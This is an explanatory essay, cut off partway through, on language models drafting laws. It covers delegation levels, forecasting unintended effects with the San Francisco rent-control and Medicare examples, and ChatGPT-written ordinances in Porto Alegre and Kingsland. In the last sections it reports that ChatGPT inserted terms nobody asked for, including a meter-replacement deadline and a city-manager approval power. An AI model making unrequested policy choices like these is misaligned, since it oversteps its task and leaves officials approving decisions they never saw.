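# Language models as drafters of legislation and their unintended policy effects

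## How laws are drafted and what language models are asked to do

Legislative drafting means turning a policy decision into the exact wording of a law. Governments and parliaments employ specialist lawyers to do it. Since 2023, legislators, city councils and ministries have also given parts of the work to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that write new text in response to an instruction (the prompt). A model needs only seconds to produce text that looks like a bill. Lawmakers still need to know whether the text is clear, fits existing law and binds the people they want it to bind. They also need to know what the law will do once people react to it, because even a law without drafting errors can harm the people it was meant to help.

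Language models appeal to lawmakers partly because drafters are scarce and drafting is slow. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) reports a chronic shortage of drafters, and Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, told the paper that AI had been on the agenda of at least two of the association's conferences. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) warns departments that even a small, simple instrument (a set of rules made under an existing Act) can take 3 to 8 weeks to draft, and a complex one 6 to 18 months. Many legislators also have no staff to help them. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, where members have neither offices nor paid staff. Priestley uses language models to summarise bills, to see how other states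 structure similar protections, and to suggest changes to draft provisions.

### From policy idea to law

The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) sets out the British procedure step by step. A department normally starts with a discussion paper and one or more public consultations. It then bids for a place in the session's programme of bills, and the responsible Cabinet committee usually receives about twice as many bids as there are places. Ministers must agree the policy before the department may send drafting instructions to Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters. The instructions state in ordinary prose what the law should achieve. Counsel sends back draft clauses, the department comments on them, and they repeat this until they agree on a text.

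The department meanwhile writes explanatory notes for the bill and forecasts its costs and benefits. The bill then goes through five stages in each House of Parliament: a formal first reading, a debate on its principles, a clause-by-clause examination in committee, a further round of amendments and a final reading. It becomes an Act when it receives Royal Assent. Not every Act is later reviewed to see how it has worked.

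Attorneys in the US Congress work in a similar order. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) starts with the problem, then moves to the specific means of solving it, and then to the draft. Sometimes attorneys should draft nothing, because an existing statute already solves the problem or Congress could persuade an agency to enforce the old law differently.

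Reviewing laws after they pass is a weak part of the process. According to the OECD's *Ex post evaluation*, only 7 of its 38 member countries require periodic evaluation of all primary laws (those passed by the legislature itself). Another 4 require it for all major laws and 13 for some laws, while 14 have no requirement. Without a requirement, governments may choose which laws to evaluate for political reasons, or wait until a law fails.

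Governments and legislatures also use language models and related tools at several points in this process other than drafting. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British tool called Consult. By the government's account, it sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments when members table too many for staff to compare by hand.

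### What a drafter decides

Wording alone can determine whom a law binds. Maine's overtime law exempted several kinds of work with perishable foods, in a list that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution". A comma after "shipment" would have made distribution a separate exempt activity, and a dairy's delivery drivers would clearly have had no claim to overtime. The law had no comma there, and the drivers sued in 2014, arguing that it exempted only packing, which they did not do. They lost in the district court but won on appeal in the First Circuit's *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017). The appeal judges found the phrase ambiguous even after considering the law's purpose and legislative history, and Maine law required them to resolve such doubts in the workers' favour. The dairy had argued that the comma was missing because drafters following the state's manual omit it before the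 last item in a list. But the manual also advises care when an item has a modifier, which gave the judges reason to doubt the dairy's claim that the missing comma did not count against its reading.

Drafters reject the view that drafting is a clerical step that follows policy design, the work of deciding what a law should do and by what means. The Queensland Government's *Drafting process* describes the drafter as "not a mere scribe", and the Cabinet Office's *Legislative drafting* (2026) puts rigorous analysis of the policy ahead of finding the right words, because drafting often exposes questions that nobody had considered. De Mounteney, the UK's chief drafter, told the journalist Suzannah Brecknell that when a provision is very hard to draft, the policy behind it does not make sense.

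*Legislative drafting* (2026), published by British drafters, illustrates the analysis with an invented case. A department is worried about the health effects of fizzy pineapple drinks and wants sales figures. In summary, the resulting clause requires any business that sells these drinks in England and has a turnover of at least £1 million to tell a regulator the volume it sold each year, within two months of the year's end. A business that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to £2,000.

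The clause fits on one page, and the drafter's covering note has 22 numbered paragraphs. The department had not mentioned a deadline, so the drafter chose two months. The drafter also gave the regulator a power, which nobody had requested, to prescribe the form of the notification, and left out the number of drinks sold because a two-litre bottle might count as one drink or several. The department had asked for the small business exemption, but the drafter noticed that it depended on turnover in the same year as the sales, so a shop could not know in January whether the duty applied to it. The drafter also pointed out that a large company might prefer to ignore the duty and pay the £2,000 penalty, and that a percentage of turnover might work better. The instructions did not cover appeals either.

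A language model has to settle the same points as anyone else who turns the same instructions into a clause. The difference is in the covering note, where a drafter raises queries. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) complains that congressional offices largely skip the exchange between expert and policymaker when they generate statutory text straight from a policy idea. The complaint is fair, but it concerns how people use the model. A user can ask for the queries as well as the clause, and can put into the prompt the questions that the House Office of the Legislative Counsel asks of every bill, such as who will enforce it and how much time people need to prepare. The alternative to a model is also not always an experienced drafter. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old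 interns write a lot of legislation, although senior staff then vet their drafts.

### Effects, forecasts and reviews

The drafter's remark about the £2,000 penalty is a forecast of how a company will behave, which rewording the sentence would not reveal. This section will also use the pineapple clause to define some terms.

The *primary effect* of a law is the direct change it makes to the thing it addresses. In this example, the regulator receives sales figures. A *secondary effect* comes from people and firms reacting to the law. A shop might stop stocking the drink to avoid the paperwork, or sell it through a separate business whose turnover stays under £1 million. A *later effect* follows from earlier effects and appears in other markets, groups or years. If enough shops dropped pineapple, manufacturers might switch to mango, and a few years later the government might conclude from low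 sales figures that the public had never much liked the pineapple drink. An *unintended effect* is any effect that the law's makers did not aim for, whether or not someone foresaw it. For example, the drafter foresaw that companies might pay the penalty instead of reporting their sales, but that would still be an unintended effect.

An *impact assessment* is an official forecast of a proposed law's costs, benefits and other effects. The UK government generally requires one for regulation that affects businesses, civil society organisations or public services, and the department publishes it alongside the bill. Every forecast relies on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the law. For example, if sales of pineapple drinks fell by a tenth in the law's first year, but sales of all fizzy drinks fell by a tenth too, the law may have changed nothing.

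Because forecasts fail, lawmakers can also write checks into a law to detect the failures. A *monitoring threshold* is a value of a measured quantity, fixed in advance, at which someone must review, change or end the law. For example, the pineapple clause might require the regulator to report to Parliament if the number of shops selling the drink falls by a fifth. Such a rule works only if someone measures the quantity and someone has a duty to act on it. A *review clause* creates that duty by requiring a named body to examine how the law is working at a set date or after a set event. A *sunset clause* is stronger because it ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. San Francisco's rent control, the first case below, provides a real chain of effects and the numbers needed to set a threshold.

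### How a language model produces a draft

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes how a model generates text. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers. From these it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the selection involves chance, the same prompt can yield two different clauses. The probabilities come from the text on which developers trained the model, which explains both its fluency and its errors. Statutory duties usually come with deadlines, so a model is likely to supply one even if the instructions do not mention it. A reference to "section 26(2)" is an equally natural continuation whether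 that section fits the clause, covers something else or was repealed five years ago.

Developers have reduced such errors in three ways. Models now commonly write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can test a definition against awkward cases and revise it. With retrieval, software adds documents to the prompt, such as the current text of an Act, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. With tool use, the model can call other programs to search a database, do arithmetic or run a simulation. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that retrieval and specialised training make legal drafting more accurate and consistent. However, the drafting studies it describes are largely about contracts, which bind a few parties who have agreed to them, whereas a statute binds strangers who may look for loopholes. Retrieval also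 requires accessible legal texts, and the Jamaica Gleaner notes that Caribbean laws are not readily available online.

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the way language models work rules out sound policy judgement. He told McQue that they predict a sensible next word, whereas policy choices have to fit problems in the world. The premise is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow. The training text includes many studies of what past laws did, and a program that continues such text well must have picked up some regularities about how people respond to rules. Experiments are needed to find out how many it has picked up and how reliably they carry over to an untried law. Calo's worry is narrower and harder to dismiss. A model trained on existing laws will tend to reproduce their patterns, including those that a legislature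 wants to change.

### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation here means leaving a drafting or design decision to the model, either deliberately or by accepting its text without reading it. It comes in four degrees.

1. *Checking a human draft.* People write the text. The model looks for errors, gaps and contradictions, and people decide what to change.
2. *Wording a decided policy.* People settle who must do what, by when and with what penalty. The model turns those decisions into legal language.
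3. *Choosing the policy's details.* People give an aim, and the model supplies some of the deadlines, exemptions, penalties or means.
4. *Monitoring the law and proposing amendments.* The model follows data on a law in force and suggests changes to it.

In a written parliamentary answer of 19 May 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the British minister Nick Thomas-Symonds stated that officials most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts, and that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text. New Zealand's drafting office has gone a little further by testing a model that writes the first version of the notes explaining each clause of an amending bill, which a drafter then reviews (Apolitical, *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries*). A mistake in these notes could mislead a reader without changing anybody's legal duties.

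A model asked only to word a provision can easily end up choosing its details, and the user may not notice. The model fills in whatever the instructions leave open, so a short prompt delegates more than a long one. A councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, obtained one of the first chatbot-written laws with a prompt of 49 words (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026, *The Death of the Legal Author*). Fourie and colleagues propose that policymakers disclose more about their use of a model as its role moves from expression to substance. That rule is sensible for a briefing paper, but expression and substance are harder to separate in a statute, where a two-month deadline takes up only a few words of a sentence that otherwise needs only good grammar.

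Rabanos and Spaić raise the more basic question of whether text that a machine generated without any intention can be law at all. Many legal philosophers hold that a law must express the intention of some authority, but Rabanos and Spaić side with those who think it need not. If they are right, a deadline that no person chose is as binding as one that a minister chose after long debate.

The degrees also differ in how people can find mistakes. When the policy is already decided, a lawyer can check the wording before the vote by comparing it with the instructions and existing statutes. When the model chooses an exemption or a penalty, the lawyer also has to consider how people will respond, because that determines whether the choice is good. A model that proposes amendments to a law in force has to estimate the law's effects so far, which requires both data and an estimate of what would have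 happened without the law.

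## What San Francisco's rent control shows a forecast must contain

In November 1994, San Francisco's voters narrowly passed Proposition I, a ballot measure that extended the city's rent control to small apartment buildings. The measure is a good benchmark for a language model that drafts laws, because economists later studied its effects on tenants, landlords and rents. Their results show what a drafter in 1994 would have had to predict.

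The city's 1979 rent control law limited annual rent increases in existing buildings. It exempted new construction, to avoid discouraging it, and buildings of up to four units where the owner lived. Legislators saw these owners as "mom and pop" landlords who had more in common with their tenants than with a property company. Larger businesses then bought small buildings and sold a share of each to someone who lived there, which satisfied the exemption. Proposition I was partly an attempt to fix this side effect of the 1979 law.

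### How economists isolated the law's effect

Proposition I ended the exemption for small buildings but kept the one for new construction, so small buildings from 1979 or earlier came under rent control while similar buildings from 1980 onwards stayed outside it. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2018) compares a treated group of tenants, who at the end of 1993 lived in buildings of up to four units built between 1900 and 1979, with tenants in buildings of the same size built between 1980 and 1990. It follows both groups until 2016, wherever in the United States they moved, using a commercial database of address histories.

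They estimated the effect on tenants with this equation:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_{zt} + \gamma_{st} + \beta_t T_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is 1 if tenant *i* still lives at the 1993 address in year *t*, and 0 otherwise. $T_i$ is 1 for tenants in the treated group. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for the tenant's fixed characteristics, $\delta_{zt}$ for whatever happened in that zip code in that year, and $\gamma_{st}$ for the year the tenant moved in, since long-settled tenants move less. The last term is random error. $\beta_t$ is the gap that remains between treated and comparison tenants in year *t*, which is the estimated effect of the law.

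The two groups followed the same trend before the vote and diverged straight after it, which supports the comparison. When Diamond and colleagues kept only treated buildings from 1960 to 1979, which are closer in age to the comparison buildings, the estimates for tenants rose by 5 to 63%. When they defined neighbourhoods more finely, the estimates fell by 1 to 28%. Chance could explain both sets of differences from the main results. Still, economists with decades of records could not estimate the size of the effect very precisely, so a drafter who gives a precise figure in advance is overconfident.

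The design also has a weakness. The old exemption covered only buildings with a resident owner, but the study defines its treated group by size and age alone. Small buildings without a resident owner should have been under rent control since 1979. If the treated group contains many of them, the measured effects are too small.

### What the three figures count

The main effect was that covered tenants stayed longer. Six to ten years after the vote, they were 3.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be at their 1993 address. About 18% of the comparison group were still at theirs, so the relative increase is 19%, often quoted as "nearly 20%". Covered tenants were also 4.5 points more likely to be living in San Francisco, so many of those who stayed at their address would otherwise have left the city.

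The secondary effect came from landlords, who could escape rent control by selling flats to people who would live in them or by replacing a building with a new one. By the late 2000s, the number of renters in covered buildings had fallen by about 15% relative to the comparison group. Small buildings made up about 44% of San Francisco's rental housing in 1990, so the citywide loss was closer to 6 or 7%.

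The size of the landlords' reaction also depends on what one counts. Owner-occupiers replaced many of the renters, so the total number of people living in covered buildings fell by only 6.4%, which could be chance. The number of renters living in units still under rent control fell by 24.6%, because some landlords kept renting, but in new, exempt buildings. A forecast that "housing supply will fall by 15%" could therefore look accurate or badly wrong, depending on which quantity the forecaster meant.

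The later effect was a rise in rents across the city, which Diamond, McQuade and Qian estimated at 5.1% in another version of the study (2019). This figure is less certain than the first two because a shortage of rental homes raises rents in old and new buildings alike, so no group of San Francisco tenants was unaffected and could serve as a comparison. The economists had to infer the increase from the lost supply, and in 2018 they wrote only that rents "likely" rose. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they estimated the cost to tenants at $2.9 billion, with 42% of it falling on future residents.

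For some tenants, the effect was the opposite of the average. Older tenants who had lived in their homes for at least four years gained most, but those who had arrived more recently, in areas where house prices were rising fast, became less likely to stay. Landlords there had the most to gain from removing them, and could do so by paying them to leave or through certain legal evictions. A follow-up paper, *Who Pays for Rent Control?* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019), found that corporate landlords cut supply more than individual landlords did.

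Tenants Together, a Californian renters' organisation, rejected the conclusion that rent control was to blame, and *Rent Control Works* (Preston and Singh, 2018) blamed landlords' abuse of loopholes around it. The dispute matters less to a drafter than to a campaigner, because a drafter has to consider the rule and its loopholes together. A drafter who had foreseen the conversions could have tried to restrict them in the same measure. A drafter today would have fewer options, because the Costa-Hawkins Act, a 1995 state law, stops Californian cities from limiting how much landlords raise the rent between tenants. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Diamond argued that the large benefits to tenants should lead cities to look for other ways to protect them, such as tax credits or subsidies.

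### The contents of a full proposal

Drafting the clause was the easy part of Proposition I, since much of the work consisted of deleting an exemption for "owner occupied buildings containing four (4) residential units or less". *San Francisco Election Update (Archives)*, an online archive page, reproduces the deleted words.

According to the San Francisco Rent Board, the measure set base rents at their level on 1 May 1994 and took effect on 22 December. The city's ordinance gave landlords until 15 December, a week before the measure took effect, to refund anything they had charged above that level.

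A model that drafted this law and forecast its effects would have to supply the eleven items in the table below. The threshold and the required response are invented, and the other entries are based on the measure and the study.

| Item | Content for the 1994 law |
|---|---|
| Clause | Delete the exemption for small owner-occupied buildings and set base rents at their level on 1 May 1994 |
| Mechanism | Capped rents encourage tenants to stay and landlords to sell or rebuild; fewer rental homes then push up rents |
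| Direction | Tenants stay longer, rental supply falls, citywide rents rise |
| Size | 3.5 points more tenants at the same address; 15% fewer renters in covered buildings; rents up 5.1% |
| Date | Tenants respond at once, with the largest effect after six to ten years; landlords' full response takes more than ten |
| Uncertainty | A range for each size, and a probability that each link in the chain fails |
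| Affected group | Settled older tenants gain; future renters lose; corporate landlords withdraw the most housing |
| Indicator | Number of renters living in covered buildings, with condominium conversions as an early sign |
| Comparison group | Tenants and landlords of small buildings from 1980 to 1990 |
| Threshold | A 5% fall in the indicator relative to the comparison group |
| Required response | The city's legislators must vote within six months on limits to conversions |

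Economists had warned about the side effects of rent control for decades, so a forecaster in 1994 could have predicted the direction of the effects from existing research. Their sizes and dates were harder to predict. Today's language models may have been trained on the study itself, so a correct answer about San Francisco could come from memory. A later case covers how accurately models predict the effects of past policies.

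Drafters need to think about the comparison group while the law is still a draft. San Francisco had one by luck, because the 1979 law exempted buildings constructed after a certain date. If Proposition I had covered every rental building at once, nobody could have made the same comparison. A drafter can create a comparison on purpose by starting a law in some districts a year or two before others. Even then, the law may indirectly affect buildings it doesn't cover. Higher citywide rents give their owners a reason to keep renting, which would make the loss of supply in covered buildings look larger than it was.

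### How errors compound

The San Francisco forecast has three links: tenants stay, landlords withdraw housing, and rents rise. Suppose a model gets each link right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all three right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With five links, it would be about 33%.

Errors are often not independent. A model that wrongly treated condominiums as rent-controlled would miss both the landlords' reaction and the rise in rents. When errors cluster like this, more forecasts are right from start to finish than if the errors were independent. If each of the three links is right 80% of the time, the share of fully correct forecasts can range from 40%, if each link fails in a different fifth of the forecasts, to 80%, if all three always fail together. Testers therefore have to score complete forecasts to find out where in that range a model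 falls.

The links also need not form a single chain. The rent cap gave tenants a reason to stay and landlords a reason to leave the rental market, so a forecaster could be wrong about tenants and still right about rents. On the same assumptions, a forecaster would get both the landlord link and the rent link right 64% of the time.

Mistakes about size multiply in a similar way. A model that predicted two-thirds of the true fall in supply, and then two-thirds of the true effect of supply on rents, would have forecast a rent increase of about 2.3% instead of 5.1%. The council would have badly underestimated the cost to future tenants, even though the model got both directions right. Mistakes can also cancel out. A model might correctly predict that rents would rise but wrongly attribute the rise to newcomers moving to the city, and so recommend counting newcomers instead of tracking how many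 flats landlords sold off.

### What a threshold can detect

Monitoring is useful because forecasts can be wrong, but measurements can be wrong too. Suppose a law requires a review whenever officials measure a fall of at least 5% in rental supply. Suppose also that their measurements are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of measurements are within 2 points of the true value.

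If the true fall is a tolerable 2%, the measurement has to overstate the fall by 3 points to trigger a review. An error that large is 1.5 standard deviations and happens about 7% of the time. If errors are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.933⁵, or about 29%.

Suppose the true fall grows by 1.5 points a year, a little faster than in San Francisco. In year two it reaches 3%, and the measurement has a 16% probability of triggering a review that year. In year four the true fall is 6% and the probability is 69%. The table shows what happens if the legislature sets the threshold lower or higher.

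| Threshold | False alarm in one year (true fall steady at 2%) | At least one false alarm in five years | Detection in year two (true fall 3%) | Detection in year four (true fall 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| 5% | 7% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| 7% | 0.6% | 3% | 2% | 31% |

A lower threshold reveals the problem sooner but also makes officials review a law that is working tolerably, and after a few such reviews they may stop taking the alarm seriously. A higher threshold means fewer needless reviews but gives landlords longer to convert buildings, which is hard to reverse. The right choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Many false alarms are acceptable if each triggers only a review that takes two clerks a month, but not if each triggers an automatic repeal.

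Better measurement reduces false alarms and detects problems sooner. If officials cut the standard deviation to 1 point and set the threshold at 4%, the chance of a false alarm over five years drops to 11%, and the chance of detection reaches 69% in year three, a year earlier than before. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from year to year. If officials use the same flawed records every year, the same error returns. The address data in the rent-control study, for example, consistently missed many of the youngest adults. If the error never changes, the risk of a false alarm over five years stays at 7%, but additional years of data do less to reveal a problem that was missed earlier.

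The choice of indicator matters as much as the threshold. San Francisco rents rose quickly in the late 1990s and fell after the dot-com crash, so a 5% effect of the law would have been hard to detect. Conversions of flats into condominiums show landlords' reactions more directly, and the city's property records already contained them.

### Medicare's automatic cuts

A threshold also needs someone willing to act on it. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays doctors according to a fee schedule. *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (Hahn and Mulvey, 2012) explains that the schedule alone seemed unlikely to restrain total spending. In 1997 Congress therefore created the Sustainable Growth Rate, a rule that tied doctors' fees to a spending target. If spending exceeded the target, the formula lowered later fees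 until the savings made up the difference, cutting them by at most 7% in any one year (Congressional Research Service, *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments*, 2015).

The measurement worked in 2002, when spending passed the target and fees fell by 4.8%. Congress then overrode every further cut, passing 17 laws to do so between 2003 and April 2014. Some of these overrides lasted only a month. Three times in 2010, Congress let an override expire before passing the next, and the third time it had to restore the fees retroactively.

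Each override left the overspending in place, so the amount to recover kept growing. From 2006, Congress also wrote the overrides so that when one expired, fees would drop to the level they would have had without it. The 7% limit therefore no longer capped the drop. Government actuaries projected cuts of 27.4% for January 2012 and 26.5% for January 2013, and Congress prevented both.

The unused cuts also made the rule harder to repeal. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, has to assume that existing law will take effect. It therefore counted the scheduled cuts as savings, so any bill to cancel them looked expensive. In July 2012 it estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. By February 2013 the estimate had halved, mainly because spending on doctors had been lower than expected, and repeal became easier to contemplate. *Medicare legislation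 repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts* (Backer, 2015) reports that the Senate voted 92 to 8 for repeal, with a 21.2% cut pending. President Obama signed the law on 16 April 2015 (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*). The American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* reports that under the replacement, doctors again depended on last-minute overrides for several years running.

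The rule may still have saved some money. The overrides mostly froze fees or raised them by at most 2.2%, and doctors might have obtained more if negotiations had not started from a scheduled cut. But the rule did not correct spending as its makers intended, and better measurement would not have helped, because the rule required a large cut in one profession's income and Congress could cancel that cut by passing an ordinary law.

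A drafter should therefore forecast how legislators will react to an alarm as well as how landlords will react to the law. San Francisco would have faced the same difficulty. Diamond and colleagues point out that the tenants who gained from Proposition I could vote on it, while the future renters who would pay for it could not. If a 5% fall in supply had required the city to repeal rent control, sitting tenants would have had to give up their own protection. Limits on conversions would have had better prospects because they would have affected those tenants little. A duty to hold a review is milder still, but officials can hold a review and change nothing. Lawmakers who do act may over-correct if the law's effects arrive late, a problem discussed later with the United Arab Emirates' monitoring plan.

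### Tests of parts of the package

No published study appears to have asked a language model for the whole package, from clause to required response, and then scored it against what happened. One may exist, since the research is recent and scattered across several fields. A few studies have tested parts of the package or something close to it.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasons for Romanian laws with the reasons legislators gave. The models did best on laws that put European Union directives into national law. For more idiosyncratic proposals, they produced plausible reasons from general templates. An automatic measure of text similarity had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the scores from another model acting as judge, so resemblance to a reference text may be a poor way to score forecasts. The comparison also covered only legislators'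 reasons for wanting a law, not the law's effects.

Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, came closer, with a benchmark of 96 public policies from areas such as housing, health and finance. Each policy has ratings for risks such as gaming and shifted burdens, and a label for whether a government should implement, modify, pilot or block it. A program that calculates side effects from these ratings found 97.5% of those on the benchmark's list, compared with 66.3% for what Shu calls a generic LLM-style critique. But the program was given the risk ratings, and noticing the risks is a large part of a forecaster's job. The answers it had to match were also coded judgements, not measured outcomes.

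In one of Shu's further checks, the program flagged all seven types of risk and so missed none, but only 42% of its warnings concerned risks that the benchmark marked as important. When Shu limited it to two warnings per policy, 79% of them were relevant and it still found 74% of the important risks. A language model can easily list twenty possible side effects of a bill, so testers should deduct marks for the irrelevant ones.

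*No Note Is an Island* (2026), a study of a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo, does compare forecasts with real outcomes. Language models and 12 human forecasters received the text of a platform policy and up to 90 days of earlier data, and predicted whether activity would increase, decrease or stay stable. The researchers estimated what would have happened without each policy and compared that with what happened in the first two weeks and between days 29 and 90. The test therefore covers direction, date and counterfactual. However, its 40 questions came from only five policy changes, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests. The researchers also counted any difference of up to 20% as stable. By that standard, the 15% fall in renters in San Francisco's covered buildings and the 5.1% rise in citywide rents would both have counted as stable.

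## City ordinances written by ChatGPT in Porto Alegre and Kingsland

Some cities have already passed laws written largely by ChatGPT, a chatbot from the US company OpenAI. Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, adopted one about stolen water meters in 2023. Kingsland, a small city in Georgia, has adopted several, and its city manager released the ChatGPT transcripts. The two cases show how a model can make choices nobody asked it to make, and how officials can approve those choices without noticing them. They also raise the possibility that many places will adopt similar laws because they use similar models.

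### Porto Alegre's water meters

Porto Alegre's water department owns the meters outside people's homes, but it charged residents to replace stolen ones. Residents asked Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, for a law against this, and he used ChatGPT to draft one. His prompt, as translated in Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, requested a municipal law, "originating from the legislature and not the executive", that would prohibit the department from charging a property's owner to replace a stolen meter. ChatGPT took about 15 seconds, and Rabanos and Spaić note that its answer included a justification for the law as well as the text.

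Several committees examined the bill, and the 36-member council passed it unanimously in October, according to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. It took effect on 23 November 2023. Six days later Rosário announced on X that AI had written it, which his colleagues had not known. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, that if he had said so earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He thought it would have been unfair to residents to risk losing the law just because AI wrote it.

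Rosário has a point, since the law binds the water department the same way whoever wrote it. But councillors decide how closely to read a bill partly by where they think it came from, and they would normally assume that the sponsor had chosen each term and could explain it. The unanimous vote is also weak evidence that the text was good. *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, reports that Rosário picked a "purposefully boring" subject because he expected it to pass easily.

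In early 2023, by contrast, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold disclosed in a bill regulating AI models that he had used ChatGPT to help draft it, and added that its human authors were responsible for any errors. The bill still got a committee hearing that July. However, Finegold wanted to demonstrate what ChatGPT could do, so disclosure helped his case in a way it would not have helped a bill about water meters.

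### What a replacement deadline would do

According to some reports, ChatGPT added to the Porto Alegre law a deadline for replacing a stolen meter and relief from water bills if the department missed it. Rosário's prompt included neither. The evidence that the adopted law contains these terms is weaker than the evidence that Rosário wrote the prompt, so the analysis below only considers how such a clause would work, using invented prices.

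Suppose a new meter costs the department 200 reais and a household's water bill is 100 reais a month. Without a deadline, the department could put off spending the 200 reais by making the household wait. The deadline and the relief are presumably meant to give it a reason to be quick, since being two months late costs it as much as a meter.

The ban on charging already gives owners less reason to protect the meter, for example with a locked box. The relief also gives them a reason to hope that the department is late, and while they wait, no meter records how much water they use. A household would save 100 reais a month, while a laundry with a monthly bill of 2,000 reais would save ten times the price of a meter. That might be enough for the laundry's owner to close whenever the fitter comes, or to arrange the theft.

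The department might respond by demanding a police report for every missing meter, which would burden honest owners. In a wave of thefts, it would have to buy more meters while collecting less money. It would also have to recover the lost income, possibly by raising tariffs for everybody later.

A careful drafter could keep the deadline and avoid most of this by capping the relief at the price of a meter and pausing the countdown when an owner refuses access. But a councillor who asked only for a ban on charging has little reason to check whether the clause needs a cap.

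The reports about Rosário's announcement came out too soon after the law took effect to show its results, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation since. The department could do one without much difficulty by comparing the number of thefts and the average wait for a new meter before and after November 2023, and checking both against a neighbouring city that still charges residents.

### Kingsland's data centre ordinance

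In autumn 2026 the journalist Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws, as he describes in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, who has managed Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, since 2014, sent the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, with 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

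The transcripts of one unusually open official cannot show how common the practice is. They also understate what language models could do at the time, because OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers.

Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for such buildings. He found rules that DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area, had proposed. On 23 December 2025 he prompted ChatGPT: "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. On 9 March 2026 the council passed the ordinance 3–0, with one member absent. ChatGPT had written or edited most of it. Before the vote, one council member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that."

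Kingsland had copied an unfinished draft that never became law in DeKalb, the county that wrote it. DeKalb's commissioners had been working on the rules since July 2025 and were still revising them the following June, when a new draft increased the minimum distance from homes from 500 to 750 feet. They unanimously rejected the proposal on 23 June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

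DeKalb County's *An Ordinance to Amend Chapter 27, Article 4 and Article 9* (2025) is a version of the proposal dated 2 December 2025, three weeks before Spell's prompt. The table compares it with Kingsland's ordinance, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* and News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). If Spell used a different version, some of the differences could come from DeKalb's revisions.

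| Subject | DeKalb's draft | Kingsland's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Size classes | Boundaries at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 square feet | Same |
| Distance from residential land | 500 feet, or 300 beside a major road | 500 feet, or 300 across an interstate or highway |
| Buffer beside non-industrial land | 100 feet for large centres | Same |
| Noise at the property line | 65 decibels by day, 55 at night | Same figures in dBA, with day running from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
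| Generator tests | Up to 10 hours a month, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. | Up to 8 hours a month, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. |
| Cooling | Closed-loop systems only | Closed-loop systems, unless the city manager approves an alternative |
| Districts for large centres | Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial | Same, although Kingsland reportedly has no Heavy Industrial district |
| Legal form | Amendment to the county's zoning code | Separate ordinance |

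Hsieh credits ChatGPT with the ordinance's noise and water standards, but the decibel limits and the closed-loop rule were already in DeKalb's draft. Kingsland's ordinance differs in the details. Its noise limits are in dBA, a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. If DeKalb meant unweighted decibels, Kingsland's version is more lenient towards the low hum of large fans. Kingsland's rule on generator tests is stricter than DeKalb's about the number of hours but looser about the time of day. A council could reasonably prefer either version, but there is no sign that Kingsland's council compared them.

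The exception for cooling matters more because it gave Kingsland's city manager a power that, according to Tom's Hardware, the city usually gives to its planning commission or council. A closed-loop system reuses the same water and, under both texts, may not cool by evaporation. Kingsland's ordinance let the city manager approve another system if an engineer certified that it would save as much water. A developer who wanted cheaper cooling could therefore have obtained it by persuading the city manager, with no public vote.

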